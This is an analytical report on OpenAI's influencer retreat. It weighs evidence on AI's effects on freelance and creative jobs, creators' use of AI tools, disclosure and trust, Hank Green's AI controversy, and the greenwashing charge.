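The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. The researchers left out work that requires a physical presence, such as local photography, and work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. This excludes much creative work, such as directing a shoot, performing live, or helping a client who needs to see several drafts before they know what they want. The index also provides little evidence about novels, songs or films made for an audience rather than a client. Prose makes up less of the index than of most other tests, but Mazeika and colleagues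 cited research by OpenAI that put models close to human level on writing tasks common to many professions.

#### How far the score can be trusted

A sceptic could say that the test overstates AI's ability because its briefs are more complete than real ones. The freelancers wrote them or passed them on after completing the work, and the researchers checked that each one contained everything necessary. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives this objection some support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Most of these tasks were not creative, so the result is stronger evidence about AI's general reliability than about its skill at design or music.

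Cost is another reason for caution. If a client in mid-2026 had spent the full $150 on every project in the index without knowing which ones would succeed, each acceptable piece would have cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, more than the average professional price of $633. At 41.3%, it would have cost about $360, which is below that average but above the median of $200. These figures are upper limits because many projects cost less than the $150 cap, but they leave out the client's time in checking the results. Small, cheap jobs may therefore be safer than they look when a client needs professional quality.

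The test also understates the threat because it measures whether AI's work is as good as a professional's, and many clients don't need work that good. A café owner who once paid $200 for a logo may be happy with a worse one that costs almost nothing. The designer would then lose the commission even though the evaluators would record the AI's logo as a failure.

The first claim is true of a large and fast-growing share of the freelance work that a client can specify in writing, but not of most of the work the index leaves out. The best model still fails on nearly three in five projects.

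### Whether clients will replace people or commission more

A machine that halves the time a job takes doesn't necessarily halve the number of people who do it, because clients may buy more of the work if it gets cheaper. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how strongly clients respond to the price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%.

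#### An example with 100 illustrators

Imagine a town with 100 illustrators who each work 2,000 hours a year. An illustration takes ten hours at $50 an hour, so it costs $500, and clients buy 20,000 a year. Then an AI tool cuts the time to five hours. If competition forces the illustrators to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $250.

If the elasticity, *e*, stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power *e*. Each illustration now needs half the labour, so total hours change by a factor of 2 to the power (*e* − 1). Employment falls if *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

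| Response of demand | Price | Illustrations sold | Illustrators employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators keep the old price, so sales don't change | $500 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Weak (*e* = 0.5) | $250 | 28,300 | 71 |
| Proportionate (*e* = 1) | $250 | 40,000 | 100 |
| Strong (*e* = 1.5) | $250 | 56,600 | 141 |

The same tool eliminates 29 illustrators' jobs in the second row and creates 41 jobs in the last. Optimists about AI usually have something like the last row in mind. Companies that could never afford animation may start to commission it, and a small publisher may put original art on every cover.

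But the example assumes that an illustrator takes part in every commission, and a client who can get a finished picture from AI doesn't need one. If demand is strong and clients make 29% of the illustrations without an illustrator, employment falls back to 100. If they make 41% that way, the share of projects in the Remote Labor Index that Fable 5.2 can complete, employment falls to 83. The index is not a forecast for illustration, and clients who could use AI often won't, but the arithmetic shows why full automation threatens jobs much more than a tool that speeds people up. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) also distinguishes automation from augmentation, and adds that higher productivity does not automatically mean fewer jobs.

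#### The early studies of freelancers

Freelance marketplaces gave economists the first good evidence, because clients there can stop hiring from one week to the next. Economists usually compare demand for work that AI can do with demand for work that it can't, before and after a new tool appears. If demand falls much further for the work AI can do, AI is the likely reason, since another cause would probably reduce demand for both.

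Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. In the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as copywriting and proofreading, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than comparable freelancers in less affected occupations. Image generators had a similar effect on design work. Skilled freelancers with excellent records fared no better than others, and possibly worse.

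Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found a larger effect in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, which covers more than a million job posts on another freelancing platform from mid-2021 to mid-2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that needs manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each one.

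Buyers did respond strongly in one online market for images. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied what happened when the site began to admit AI-generated pictures. The number of pictures for sale grew rapidly and buyers gained from the wider choice, but sellers who did not use AI lost ground and some left. Human artists lost even though the market grew, much as in the example where clients can do without the illustrator.

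All three studies cover tools from 2022 and 2023, which wrote clumsy prose and drew hands with six fingers. The effects of those tools are a poor guide to the effects that the models of late 2026 will have.

#### Evidence from 2026

A longer study suggests that the damage to freelancers has lasted but has not turned into a collapse. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

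Siddiq and Zhang also measured how well a freelancer's education, job history, profile and ratings predict who gets hired. In the exposed categories, the combined predictive power of these signals fell by about 7.8% after ChatGPT's release, while the hourly rate became a better predictor. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. The change could matter more to an established copywriter than the drop in demand, because ten years of good reviews now give less protection against a competitor who charges half as much. The results also fit what Hui, Reshef and Zhou found about top freelancers in the first months after the release.

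The 7% fall is much smaller than the 21% fall in the earlier study of job posts, but the two figures measure different things on different sites, so comparing them can't establish that the market recovered. The 7% figure also covers a period that ended in March 2026, before the largest gains on the Remote Labor Index. If clients take about a year to change how they buy, the effect of those gains won't appear in any study until 2027.

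*Work at the Frontier*, published by OpenAI and Upwork in November, was more optimistic. It reported that demand for freelance work was shifting, that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This is the best recent evidence for the view that clients will commission more, but both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork takes a share of freelancers' fees. A larger average budget for AI-related projects is also compatible with less work overall, if the small, simple jobs have disappeared because clients now do them in ChatGPT. An illustrator who lived on those jobs does not benefit from a $5,000 project that combines design with software.

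#### Other reasons why jobs disappear

Freelance posts and entry-level vacancies fell for several reasons. The pandemic had pushed much work online, and some of that demand was always going to fade. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and companies cut spending on marketing and new software. Comparing categories of work controls for causes that affect all of them equally, but not for cuts in marketing budgets, which hit copywriters and designers harder than accountants.

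Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tried to address this problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Because they compared workers within the same company, a firm's general decision to cut costs can't easily explain the gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

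The study's clearest cases were software developers and customer-service staff, so it is only indirect evidence about creative workers. It does suggest that junior workers would lose out first. Senior designers can now give AI the sort of work that junior designers do, such as resizing banners and cleaning up photographs, and without those junior jobs it is harder to become a senior designer.

Economists who look at the whole labour market are much less worried. Angelo cited a February 2026 study of 6,000 chief executives and other managers, in which about two-thirds used AI but the vast majority had seen little effect on their operations. US employers added 178,000 jobs in March, and unemployment was 4.3%. Lorica concluded in August that AI was changing work faster than it was changing employment. A week later, Smith (2026) argued in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that people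 in the technology industry treat job loss as an article of faith and rarely offer concrete arguments for it.

AI has shrunk fewer workforces than survey respondents expected. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compared two of the consulting firm McKinsey's annual surveys. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the second, 14% said that it had, and about two-thirds reported little or no change. This gap is a reason for caution about studies that count how many jobs are "exposed" to AI, since exposure means only that AI could do some of the tasks in a job. Employers may still keep the worker because of habit, the cost of changing how they operate, the legal risks or the tasks that AI can't do.

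National figures nevertheless do little to reassure an illustrator who is worried about losing work. US employers have about two million people in arts, design, entertainment and media jobs. If a tenth of them lost their jobs and found nothing else, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than it often changes in a month. Freelancers' losses are even harder to see in the figures, because US statisticians count anyone who did an hour of paid work in the week of the survey as employed. A freelance writer who has lost half her clients therefore doesn't appear as unemployed.

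Some people think the calm can't last. Two days after Fable 5.2's release, Hinchcliffe (2026) argued in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the economy's ability to automate mental work was improving much faster than its ability to create new work. That is a forecast, but the jump from 15.8% to 41.3% is a reason to give less weight to the spring's reassuring data.

#### Writers, illustrators, musicians and others

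AI affects creative occupations differently, partly because they have different buyers. Most of the evidence on individual occupations comes from surveys, and people who have lost work may be more likely to reply to them.

The freelance studies found that AI hurt writers with business clients early on. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), and 39% said that AI had already reduced their income. Novelists sell their books to readers, who can't get a favourite author's next book from a machine, but many also live partly on copywriting and similar jobs, and some may have lost that work.

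Illustrators reported losing work to AI sooner than most. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, about a quarter of illustrators and more than a third of translators said they had already lost work to it. The survey is now nearly three years old and predates every model on the Remote Labor Index.

Musicians face a flood of AI songs, but those songs have so far drawn few listeners. Deezer, a French streaming service that detects AI music, said in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. These tracks drew only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that most of those plays were fraudulent, generated by software to collect royalties. Musicians who write background music for advertisements are in a weaker position than performers with fans, because advertisers mainly need music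 that fits the footage.

Voice actors have won some protection by contract. After a strike that lasted almost a year, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement with video-game companies in 2025 that requires consent before a company uses a digital copy of a performer's voice. The agreement binds only the companies that signed it, so it doesn't stop a small business from using a synthetic voice in a training video, a job that might once have gone to a new actor.

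Video editors may face the quickest change. In 2025, AI agents delivered truncated files, but by mid-2026 they could produce a rough animated advertisement in time with its soundtrack. The index measures quite well the work of assembling footage to a written brief, but it leaves out work such as debating with a director which take is funnier.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the critics' second claim. Some clients have replaced creative workers with AI, and freelancers who do small commissioned writing jobs have lost the most. The rise in demand that optimists expect has not yet made up for these losses in the categories researchers have measured. There is no good evidence of mass job losses across the creative professions.

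### Whether influencers are replaceable

The claim that influencers are promoting their own replacement is stronger for some parts of their business than for others. AI can increasingly make videos, but influencers also sell access to an audience that feels it knows them, and that relationship is harder to copy.

AI can replace influencers most directly with synthetic ones. The Clueless, a Barcelona agency, created a pink-haired character called Aitana López in 2023 after losing projects because of problems with human models and influencers. Its founder said the character earned about €3,000 a month on average and up to €10,000 in a good month. A synthetic character doesn't cancel, age, ask for more money or get into trouble on X. Some marketing managers may have found that last quality appealing after the criticism of OpenAI's guests.

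These sums are small compared with what advertisers pay human creators. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, estimated that US advertisers would spend $37 billion on influencers and other online creators in 2025, up 26% in a year. By then ChatGPT had been out for three years and AI video tools were already in use. If brands were replacing human influencers on a large scale, total spending on them should not have grown so fast.

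Total spending is a poor guide to the typical influencer's income, however. A few people with huge followings earn much of the money, so the total could rise while most influencers earned less. Advertisers could also change what they buy without the total showing it.

#### How audiences respond

Audiences seem to have become less welcoming of AI material as it has become more common. In surveys by Billion Dollar Boy, an influencer marketing agency, 60% of consumers in 2023 preferred influencers' AI-generated content to their ordinary content, but only 26% did in 2025. The agency asked about content that real influencers make with AI, not about synthetic influencers. It earns its money by placing human influencers, but its business also includes AI campaigns, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fall.

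When the clothing company Guess ran an advertisement with an AI-generated model in the August 2025 issue of American *Vogue*, some readers said they would cancel their subscriptions. Those readers knew the model was artificial. Many viewers of a six-second clip won't know, and as the pictures improve, their dislike of AI will protect human influencers only if someone tells them the clip is AI-generated.

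Synthetic influencers also can't honestly claim to have used a product. Aitana López, for example, can't report that a mattress helped her sleep better. This is a legal problem as well as a commercial one, because the FTC expects endorsements to reflect real experience. Products whose appeal depends on someone having used them therefore need a human influencer, while a dress that only has to look good in a photograph can be promoted without one.

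OpenAI's own behaviour is evidence on this question. It sells tools that can write a script and generate pictures of people enjoying a retreat, but it invited real people to Wildflower Farms, presumably because their followers already trusted them. The agency working for Build American AI also hired human influencers.

#### Where influencers could still lose

AI avatars in ordinary advertisements may threaten influencers more than synthetic celebrities do. Many influencers earn part of their income by making simple videos in which they hold up a product and talk to the camera, which brands run as advertisements on their own accounts. The speaker needs a natural manner for this work but doesn't need a following. In 2024 TikTok began to offer advertisers digital avatars that can read a script in many languages. TikTok based some of these on paid actors, so a few people earn something from the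 avatars while many others lose the chance to make the videos.

The clothing company H&M tried a more generous arrangement in 2025, when it made digital copies of 30 models and let the models keep the rights to them. Each model could then earn money from pictures without posing for them. An influencer with a recognisable face could do the same. This arrangement protects the person whose likeness the company wants, but not the photographer, make-up artist or lesser-known model it would have hired for the shoot.

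AI-generated video could hurt influencers by competing for attention, even if no brand replaces them with AI. In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched feeds made up entirely of AI-generated video. People can't watch an influencer's posts while they watch these clips, and advertisers pay for attention. The effect on incomes is hard to measure because platforms constantly change their recommendation systems, and an influencer whose views fall by a fifth usually can't tell why.

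ChatGPT may compete more directly with the guests who give career advice than AI-generated influencers do. Someone who used to watch five videos about asking for a raise can now describe her boss to a chatbot and get advice specific to her situation. Grace McCarrick's followers may keep watching because they like her, but those who came only for advice have less reason to return.

Guests who explain AI tools are in the opposite position. Each new product gives Justyn Berkovits another video to make and a larger audience that needs the explanation. He could lose that audience if the tools became so easy to use that nobody needed lessons, but in the summer of 2026 the spread of AI was creating demand for his work. The charge that the guests were advertising their own replacement therefore fits the career advisers better than the guests who explain AI.

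## What attendees could learn about AI in content creation

The guests who defended themselves said they had gone to learn. The argument is that influencers who master AI early can make better videos, or make them faster, and can then teach followers whose jobs are changing.

Grace McCarrick made the fullest case for attending. When a commenter accused her of selling her morals, she replied that she was "supremely excited about AI", Marketing-Interactive reported. She said that when a sweeping change is coming, she will take any opportunity "to be in the room" with the people directing it. On LinkedIn she promised to post "cool use cases" that could help people at any stage of their careers. Megan Lieu, baffled by the hostile comments, wrote that she was "moving in the direction of change, not against it". The Instagram user @nat.lucyy wrote, in a caption that Sataua quoted, that she was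 letting her AI assistant do the work so that she could enjoy more of the surroundings.

Of these statements, only McCarrick's promise to publish useful examples is easy to check, and none of the news coverage followed up on it. In the video from her cabin, Lieu instead advised influencers who wanted trips like hers to start posting on LinkedIn, according to SAN.

### What the classes covered

Reports give few details of the classes. SAN saw pictures of guests in meeting rooms, and Quartz (2026) listed ChatGPT Work among the subjects. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s first influencer trip draws backlash over AI ethics and optics* gives the most specific description, mentioning drafting documents and presentations. ContentGrip is a marketing blog that uses AI to help write its articles, so it is a weak source, but the description fits the product.

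No report mentions a class on writing scripts, filming or editing, so the guests probably learned more about office work than about making videos. That could still be useful, because an influencer with 100,000 followers runs a small company and has to write proposals and chase invoices. For guests who give career advice, office work is also the subject of their videos. A class on slide decks might give McCarrick something to teach, even if it did little for the way she films herself.

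### How many influencers already use AI

Most influencers had probably tried AI long before the retreat. In 2025 Adobe surveyed more than 16,000 people in eight countries who publish creative work online. In its *Creators' Toolkit Report*, 86% said they used generative AI, most often for editing and enhancing material (55%), generating new images or video (52%) and coming up with ideas (48%). Adobe sells AI tools for design and video, so it benefits from a high figure, and the figure includes people who used AI only once for a minor edit. Use is similar in public relations, at 80%, according to a Muck Rack survey cited by Axios.

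These figures weaken the claim that the guests were getting an early start. Several guests already taught AI for a living. The retreat could give them early familiarity with one new product, a smaller advantage.

### AI at each step of an influencer's work

The value of learning to use AI depends on the step in making content, such as a three-minute video a career adviser might post about asking for a raise.

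A chatbot can give an influencer who posts career advice fifty angles on a subject in a few seconds. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, a study of artists who use image generators, notes early findings that AI's ideas cost less than people's and are often better. But other career advisers who make the same request to the same model will get many of the same suggestions. The suggestions also can't draw on her own experience, such as being fired a week after asking for a raise, unless she includes it in her request.

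**Research.** Current tools can search the web, find studies of pay negotiations and summarise them. In Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, Kanta Dihal, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, said people can hardly keep up with new research without some help filtering it. Joe Hanson, who hosts the science series *Be Smart*, has used AI to get through complicated topics. Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist who makes science videos, prefers to ask other scientists about fields she doesn't know. This is slower, but a colleague can tell her that a famous result is wrong or that she has asked the wrong question. A chatbot may also tell her, but she will find it harder to notice when it has missed such a problem. AI summaries can also overstate a finding or attribute it to the wrong paper, so influencers still have to read the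 sources.

AI can turn notes into a competent script of the right length, and can imitate someone's style if it has enough examples, but the result may sound like everyone else's. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely heavily on AI for writing start to talk like it. That is a drawback for an influencer whose followers come partly for her turn of phrase, even if each script is good.

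**Filming.** Video generators can supply background shots, such as a nervous employee outside a manager's door, that the influencer would otherwise have to film or license. Digital avatars can read the whole script but have no experience of their own to report. Generated shots still contain small errors, such as a coffee mug that changes shape between cuts.

Editing and captioning may be the easiest places to save time with AI. Software can transcribe a recording, cut pauses and repeated sentences, clean up the sound, reformat the video for each platform, and write and translate captions. Names, accents and technical terms cause errors, and a joke may fall flat when translated into a language the influencer can't check.

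**Sponsor correspondence.** ChatGPT Work fits this step best. It can draft a proposal, turn audience figures into slides and compare a contract with the previous one. But if it gets a number wrong in a proposal, the influencer has misled a sponsor about her audience. She is also bound by any contract clause it overlooks, such as one that lets the company reuse her face for two years.

**Analytics.** Influencers can use AI to analyze a spreadsheet of views and find possible reasons some videos did better. Baxter told Scientific American that she uses it to understand what her audience cares about. The usual problem is too little data. Suppose an influencer has posted 20 videos, five of which open with a question. The other 15 averaged 10,000 views. Four of the five also got 10,000, but one went viral and got 200,000. That raises the average for the five to 48,000, so a careless analyst would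 conclude that opening with a question multiplies views almost fivefold. A good model's answer may include a warning about this, particularly if she asks for one.

The best-documented use of ChatGPT Work in a small media business comes from OpenAI, which sells the product. *ATV Big Air Tour turned 3 days of work into 3 hours*, which OpenAI published a month after the retreat, describes a motorsport show whose two leaders run 26 events around the United States. They used photographs of their merchandise to build an inventory website in 15 minutes, and cut the time spent counting and reordering stock from three days to three hours. They also saved seven hours a week on checking event listings. An influencer who sells T-shirts might well get similar savings.

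The same page gives a 1,223% increase in "OpenAI search and user-bot hits", which are visits to the site by OpenAI's software. This is a more doubtful success, because some of the visits may have led a family to buy tickets but the number doesn't measure that.

### Experiments on creative work with AI

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from the talent of the people who choose to use it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write stories of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. They rated stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% more novel than stories by writers who worked alone. The least creative writers gained most, with their stories rated up to 27% better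 written and 23% more enjoyable.

But the stories that drew on AI were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. The problem is worse for influencers, who compete for the same audience, than for the people in the experiment, who didn't. If a hundred career advisers improve their videos with the same ideas, each video may be better, but none will stand out.

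In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25% more work afterwards, and viewers became about 50% more likely to mark their work as a favourite. The most original works became more novel in subject matter, but the average work became less novel. These artists had chosen to adopt AI, so the evidence about cause is weaker than in an experiment. Favourites on an art site in 2022 or 2023 are also little guide to how a TikTok audience would react now.

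Newer research suggests that the way people and AI divide the work matters. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people wrote a story without AI on the first day. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of working with AI. AI did the smallest share of the creative work in "Human Creativity", a larger share in "Copilot", and the largest in "Human Confirmation". GPT-4o then labeled each story with every genre it included, from a list of nine.

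| How people wrote | Average number of genres in each story |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.45 |
| Human Creativity | 3.55 |
| Copilot | 3.76 |
| Human Confirmation | 4.07 |

As AI did more of the creative work, the stories mixed more genres, drew less on the writers' personal experience and relied more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. A check with a second AI model broadly supported this pattern. Personal experience is most of what an influencer has to offer, so the finding is a reason for her not to use AI when explaining what happened to her in a video.

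Image generators show a similar dependence on the person using them. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, people rated pictures on qualities such as originality, vividness and how much they liked them. Trained artists scored highest, followed by people without artistic training. An image generator came close to the untrained group when it worked from human ideas, and scored lowest when it had little guidance. The generators in that study are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. It seems likely that guidance still helps as much, but that is also unknown.

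Researchers disagree somewhat about who gains most from AI. Doshi and Hauser found the largest benefit among weaker writers, and *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, describes AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser. But the review also cites a workplace study in which AI took over repetitive early work and the benefit depended on the employee's skill. These findings are compatible, because AI's ideas help people who have none of their own, and the time it saves helps people who know how to use it. A beginner with 500 followers might benefit more from AI's suggestions, while an experienced influencer might benefit more from letting it write captions.

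### The cost of being seen to use AI

Those experiments mostly measure the work. Influencers also have to worry about what people think of them for using AI, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 1,539 US consumers in October 2025. Half said they would prefer to give their business to brands that don't use generative AI in their advertising and other public content. In a separate Gartner survey of 307 consumers in March 2026, 49% thought generative AI had lowered the quality of content. Among Gen Z and millennials, who make up much of the audience on TikTok and Instagram, the figure was 57%.

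The second survey is so small that even with a random sample, the 49% could be off by about six percentage points, and the figure for younger people by more. Both surveys also measured opinions, and people often buy from companies they say they would rather avoid. Many people who object to AI in advertisements presumably use ChatGPT.

In 2025, YouTube tried a feature that used AI to pick excerpts from videos and assemble them into a slideshow answering a viewer's search, but later dropped it. "People just didn't like it," a YouTube vice-president told the news site Semafor, according to Rogelberg's *‘I’m mortified’* (2026). She said viewers wanted to hear from the people who had made the videos.

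#### Whether to tell the audience

Being open about using AI can reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this effect for work ranging from messages and data analysis to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants consistently found that people trusted someone less after they admitted to using AI. In one experiment, potential clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about 20%.

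The loss of trust was smaller among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, though it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. So an influencer who uses AI can either disclose it and lose some trust or hide it and risk losing more.

The choice depends on how likely she is to be caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure would lower trust by 10 points and exposure would lower it by 25. Saying nothing would then lose her less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 40%. If each video carries a 1% chance of a telltale slip, the chance of at least one slip passes 40% after 51 videos, or about seven weeks of daily posting. For someone who posts that often, disclosure is the better policy even on selfish grounds. Her followers may also think they are entitled to know, however unlikely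 she is to be caught.

The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with 40 news readers, in which a detailed account of how AI had helped with an article reduced trust but a one-line note didn't. The sample is too small to settle much, but if the result holds for influencers, a short label with a link to more information might work better than a detailed account. Schilke and Reimann wrote for the University of Arizona that the penalty they found may fade once AI is more common and reliable.

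Creators who are honest about how they work can still be falsely accused of using AI. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) gives the example of Jerry Falade, an author whose $2 million book deal collapsed in the summer of 2026 amid rumours that he had used AI, which he denied. The trade publication Deadline reported that the real worry was money, because doubts about who wrote the book could leave it and any film adaptation without copyright protection. Deadline itself annoyed readers with a headline implying that the director Gregg Araki had used AI in a film, when the technology was a kind of audio processing much older than chatbots. An influencer could face a problem like Falade's if a sponsor wants exclusive rights to her work.

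### Hank Green's summer

The best-known case of an influencer caught up in these questions is Hank Green's, which began just before the retreat. Green has made educational videos for almost twenty years and has about 32 million subscribers across his channels. He runs the Vlogbrothers channel with his brother, the novelist John Green, and helped create SciShow and Crash Course. He had often criticised AI companies, though he described himself as "not a pure AI-hater".

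On 22 July 2026, Hank Green posted a video about stars with a graphic showing how the volume of a sphere grows with its radius. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) describes the graphic as clearly AI-generated, and its mathematics was wrong. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight. Green apologised, said he had found the image online in a hurry, and cut that part of the video.

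A week later, in a question-and-answer video, Green said "I appreciate the pushback" for no apparent reason. Chatbots often use the phrase when a user disagrees with them, so many viewers concluded that he was reading a script from ChatGPT. He replied on X that he had improvised the line and was addressing a guest in the video. He also said he had used ChatGPT for research and had been under great pressure to finish. This didn't satisfy his critics, and he deleted the post.

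He then wrote a longer apology on Reddit. He still denied that AI had written the script, but admitted relying on it too heavily for research. In the passages Rogelberg quoted, he said that AI had quickly given him "a lot of papers I didn't know existed", but had kept him from finding his own way into a subject. He added that he had been working so fast that his own process was no longer clear to him. He paused his personal channel and two daily word games.

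Accounts disagree about whether Green used AI to write the script. An article by a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) states that he left AI phrasing in a script and read it out, and that he admitted using AI to write scripts. Scientific American accepts his denial. Plagiarism Today considers the question open. That is the most defensible position, because a common phrase can't prove who wrote it and nobody has published the script. Green's admission about research stands whether or not AI wrote the script.

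On 7 August Green announced an AI policy with five rules, which UTS printed in full:

1. AI will not write, edit or outline any part of a script.
2. A person will always come up with the main argument of a video.
3. AI will not generate images or music for a video, and he will try to remove anything that slips in.
4. He will never trust a chatbot's output as a source.
5. Educational videos will link to primary sources.

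Part of the policy was already in place when Green told Digiday that any words by ChatGPT in a script would be "a failure of the policy". The new rules also forbid AI outlines, but he can still ask a chatbot to find papers as long as he reads and cites them. He had apologised for relying on chatbots too much for this. This is a fairly sensible division of labour, and close to what the other science communicators described.

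The journalist Matthew Zeitlin, whom Axios quoted, pointed out that Green was "actually experiencing AI-assisted productivity increases", just as AI companies promise. Green got through more research and made more videos, but he also lost track of how he was working and upset many of the people he made the videos for. A class at the retreat that covered only the productivity gains would have left out these problems, which influencers most need to hear about.

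Green's case is less relevant to someone like Justyn Berkovits, whose followers come to him for AI tools. Plagiarism Today notes that some audiences expect an influencer to use AI and might feel more betrayed by one who didn't. McCarrick's position is closer to Green's, because her advice on soft skills depends on her audience believing that she understands people.

### Whether the guests needed a resort to learn this

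Attendees did not need to travel to a cabin to learn to use ChatGPT Work. OpenAI already offered free training online, and there were many free tutorials, some by the guests themselves.

The guests can reasonably reply that the people who built the product can answer questions a tutorial can't cover, such as how it applies to an influencer's own contract or why a feature works as it does. According to The Week, McCarrick valued being in a room with people who work on it. Two days away from ordinary work also give someone time to practise, which many people who sign up for free courses never find. Influencers who accept an invitation also aren't responsible for the company's choice of hotel.

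This reply justifies a workshop with OpenAI's staff but doesn't explain why it needed a luxury resort. It also depends on the guests having learned something they couldn't have found online. The quotations in the press describe the event as thoughtful and exciting. An unexpected technique or a frank answer from an engineer would have been much better evidence of learning, and McCarrick's promised use cases could still provide it.

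The other difficulty is that OpenAI, the seller, chose what to teach. Meredith Lynch called the retreat a "propaganda trip" meant to "sanitize" an unpopular technology through beautiful content. She was talking mainly about the setting, since she also said that a dinner for Claude wouldn't have bothered her as much, but her point also applies to the classes. A company launching a product has little reason to teach people which jobs the product does badly, or to discuss cases like Green's. It has even less reason to recommend a competitor, although a model from Anthropic led the Remote Labor Index that July.

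Selective teaching can still be accurate. People who learn to use a camera from its manufacturer, or accounting software from the firm that sells it, aren't usually deceived, and those companies know their products best. OpenAI also said that it welcomed tough questions, and several guests knew enough about AI to ask them. Lieu is a data scientist, and an influencer who reviews AI tools for a living can compare ChatGPT Work with its rivals afterward.

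Unlike someone who buys a camera, who is usually learning for himself, the guests were learning on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people who weren't there, so whatever the classes left out could also be missing from what those people heard. A guest could fix this by testing the product on her own work for a month and publishing both the failures and the successes, alongside results from a competing tool. Her followers would learn more from that than from a tour of the cabin, and it would be good evidence that she had gone to learn.

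## The environmental objection and the charge of greenwashing

Commenters could illustrate the environmental complaint easily by contrasting the retreat's beekeeping and honey jars with OpenAI's data centres. Users of X, Reddit, TikTok and Instagram accused OpenAI of greenwashing, according to 凤凰网科技, and some blamed the guests for promoting AI without discussing its effects on the environment.

The critics claimed both that OpenAI damages the environment and that it used the retreat to make people think otherwise. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. If OpenAI had held two days of the same classes at a conference hotel in Manhattan, the event would have had the same connection to data centres but would probably have drawn fewer jokes about them.

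### What greenwashing means

The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay. He had seen a card at a resort in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, while the resort was building more bungalows.

Some scholars define greenwashing more broadly than others. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines it narrowly, as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) includes any communication that misleads people into thinking too well of an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products, even if it contains no misleading claim.

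On the available evidence, the charge of greenwashing fails under the narrow definition, because no outlet has reported that OpenAI made any environmental claim at the retreat. The classes covered office software, and the company replies that reporters quoted were about education and debate.

A critic could answer that pictures can imply claims too. The FTC accepts this in its *Green Guides* (2012), which explain how the law on deceptive advertising applies to environmental marketing. One example is an advertisement that shows a laser printer in a bird's nest, surrounded by dense forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." in green. There is no explicit claim of an environmental benefit, but the FTC considers the advertisement deceptive because the pictures and text together imply one.

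OpenAI's logo beside a jar of honey looks a little like the advertisement showing a printer in a nest. But that advertisement also had a slogan that invited an environmental reading, and nobody has reported a similar slogan from the retreat. Most viewers would take the honey as a souvenir of a farm resort.

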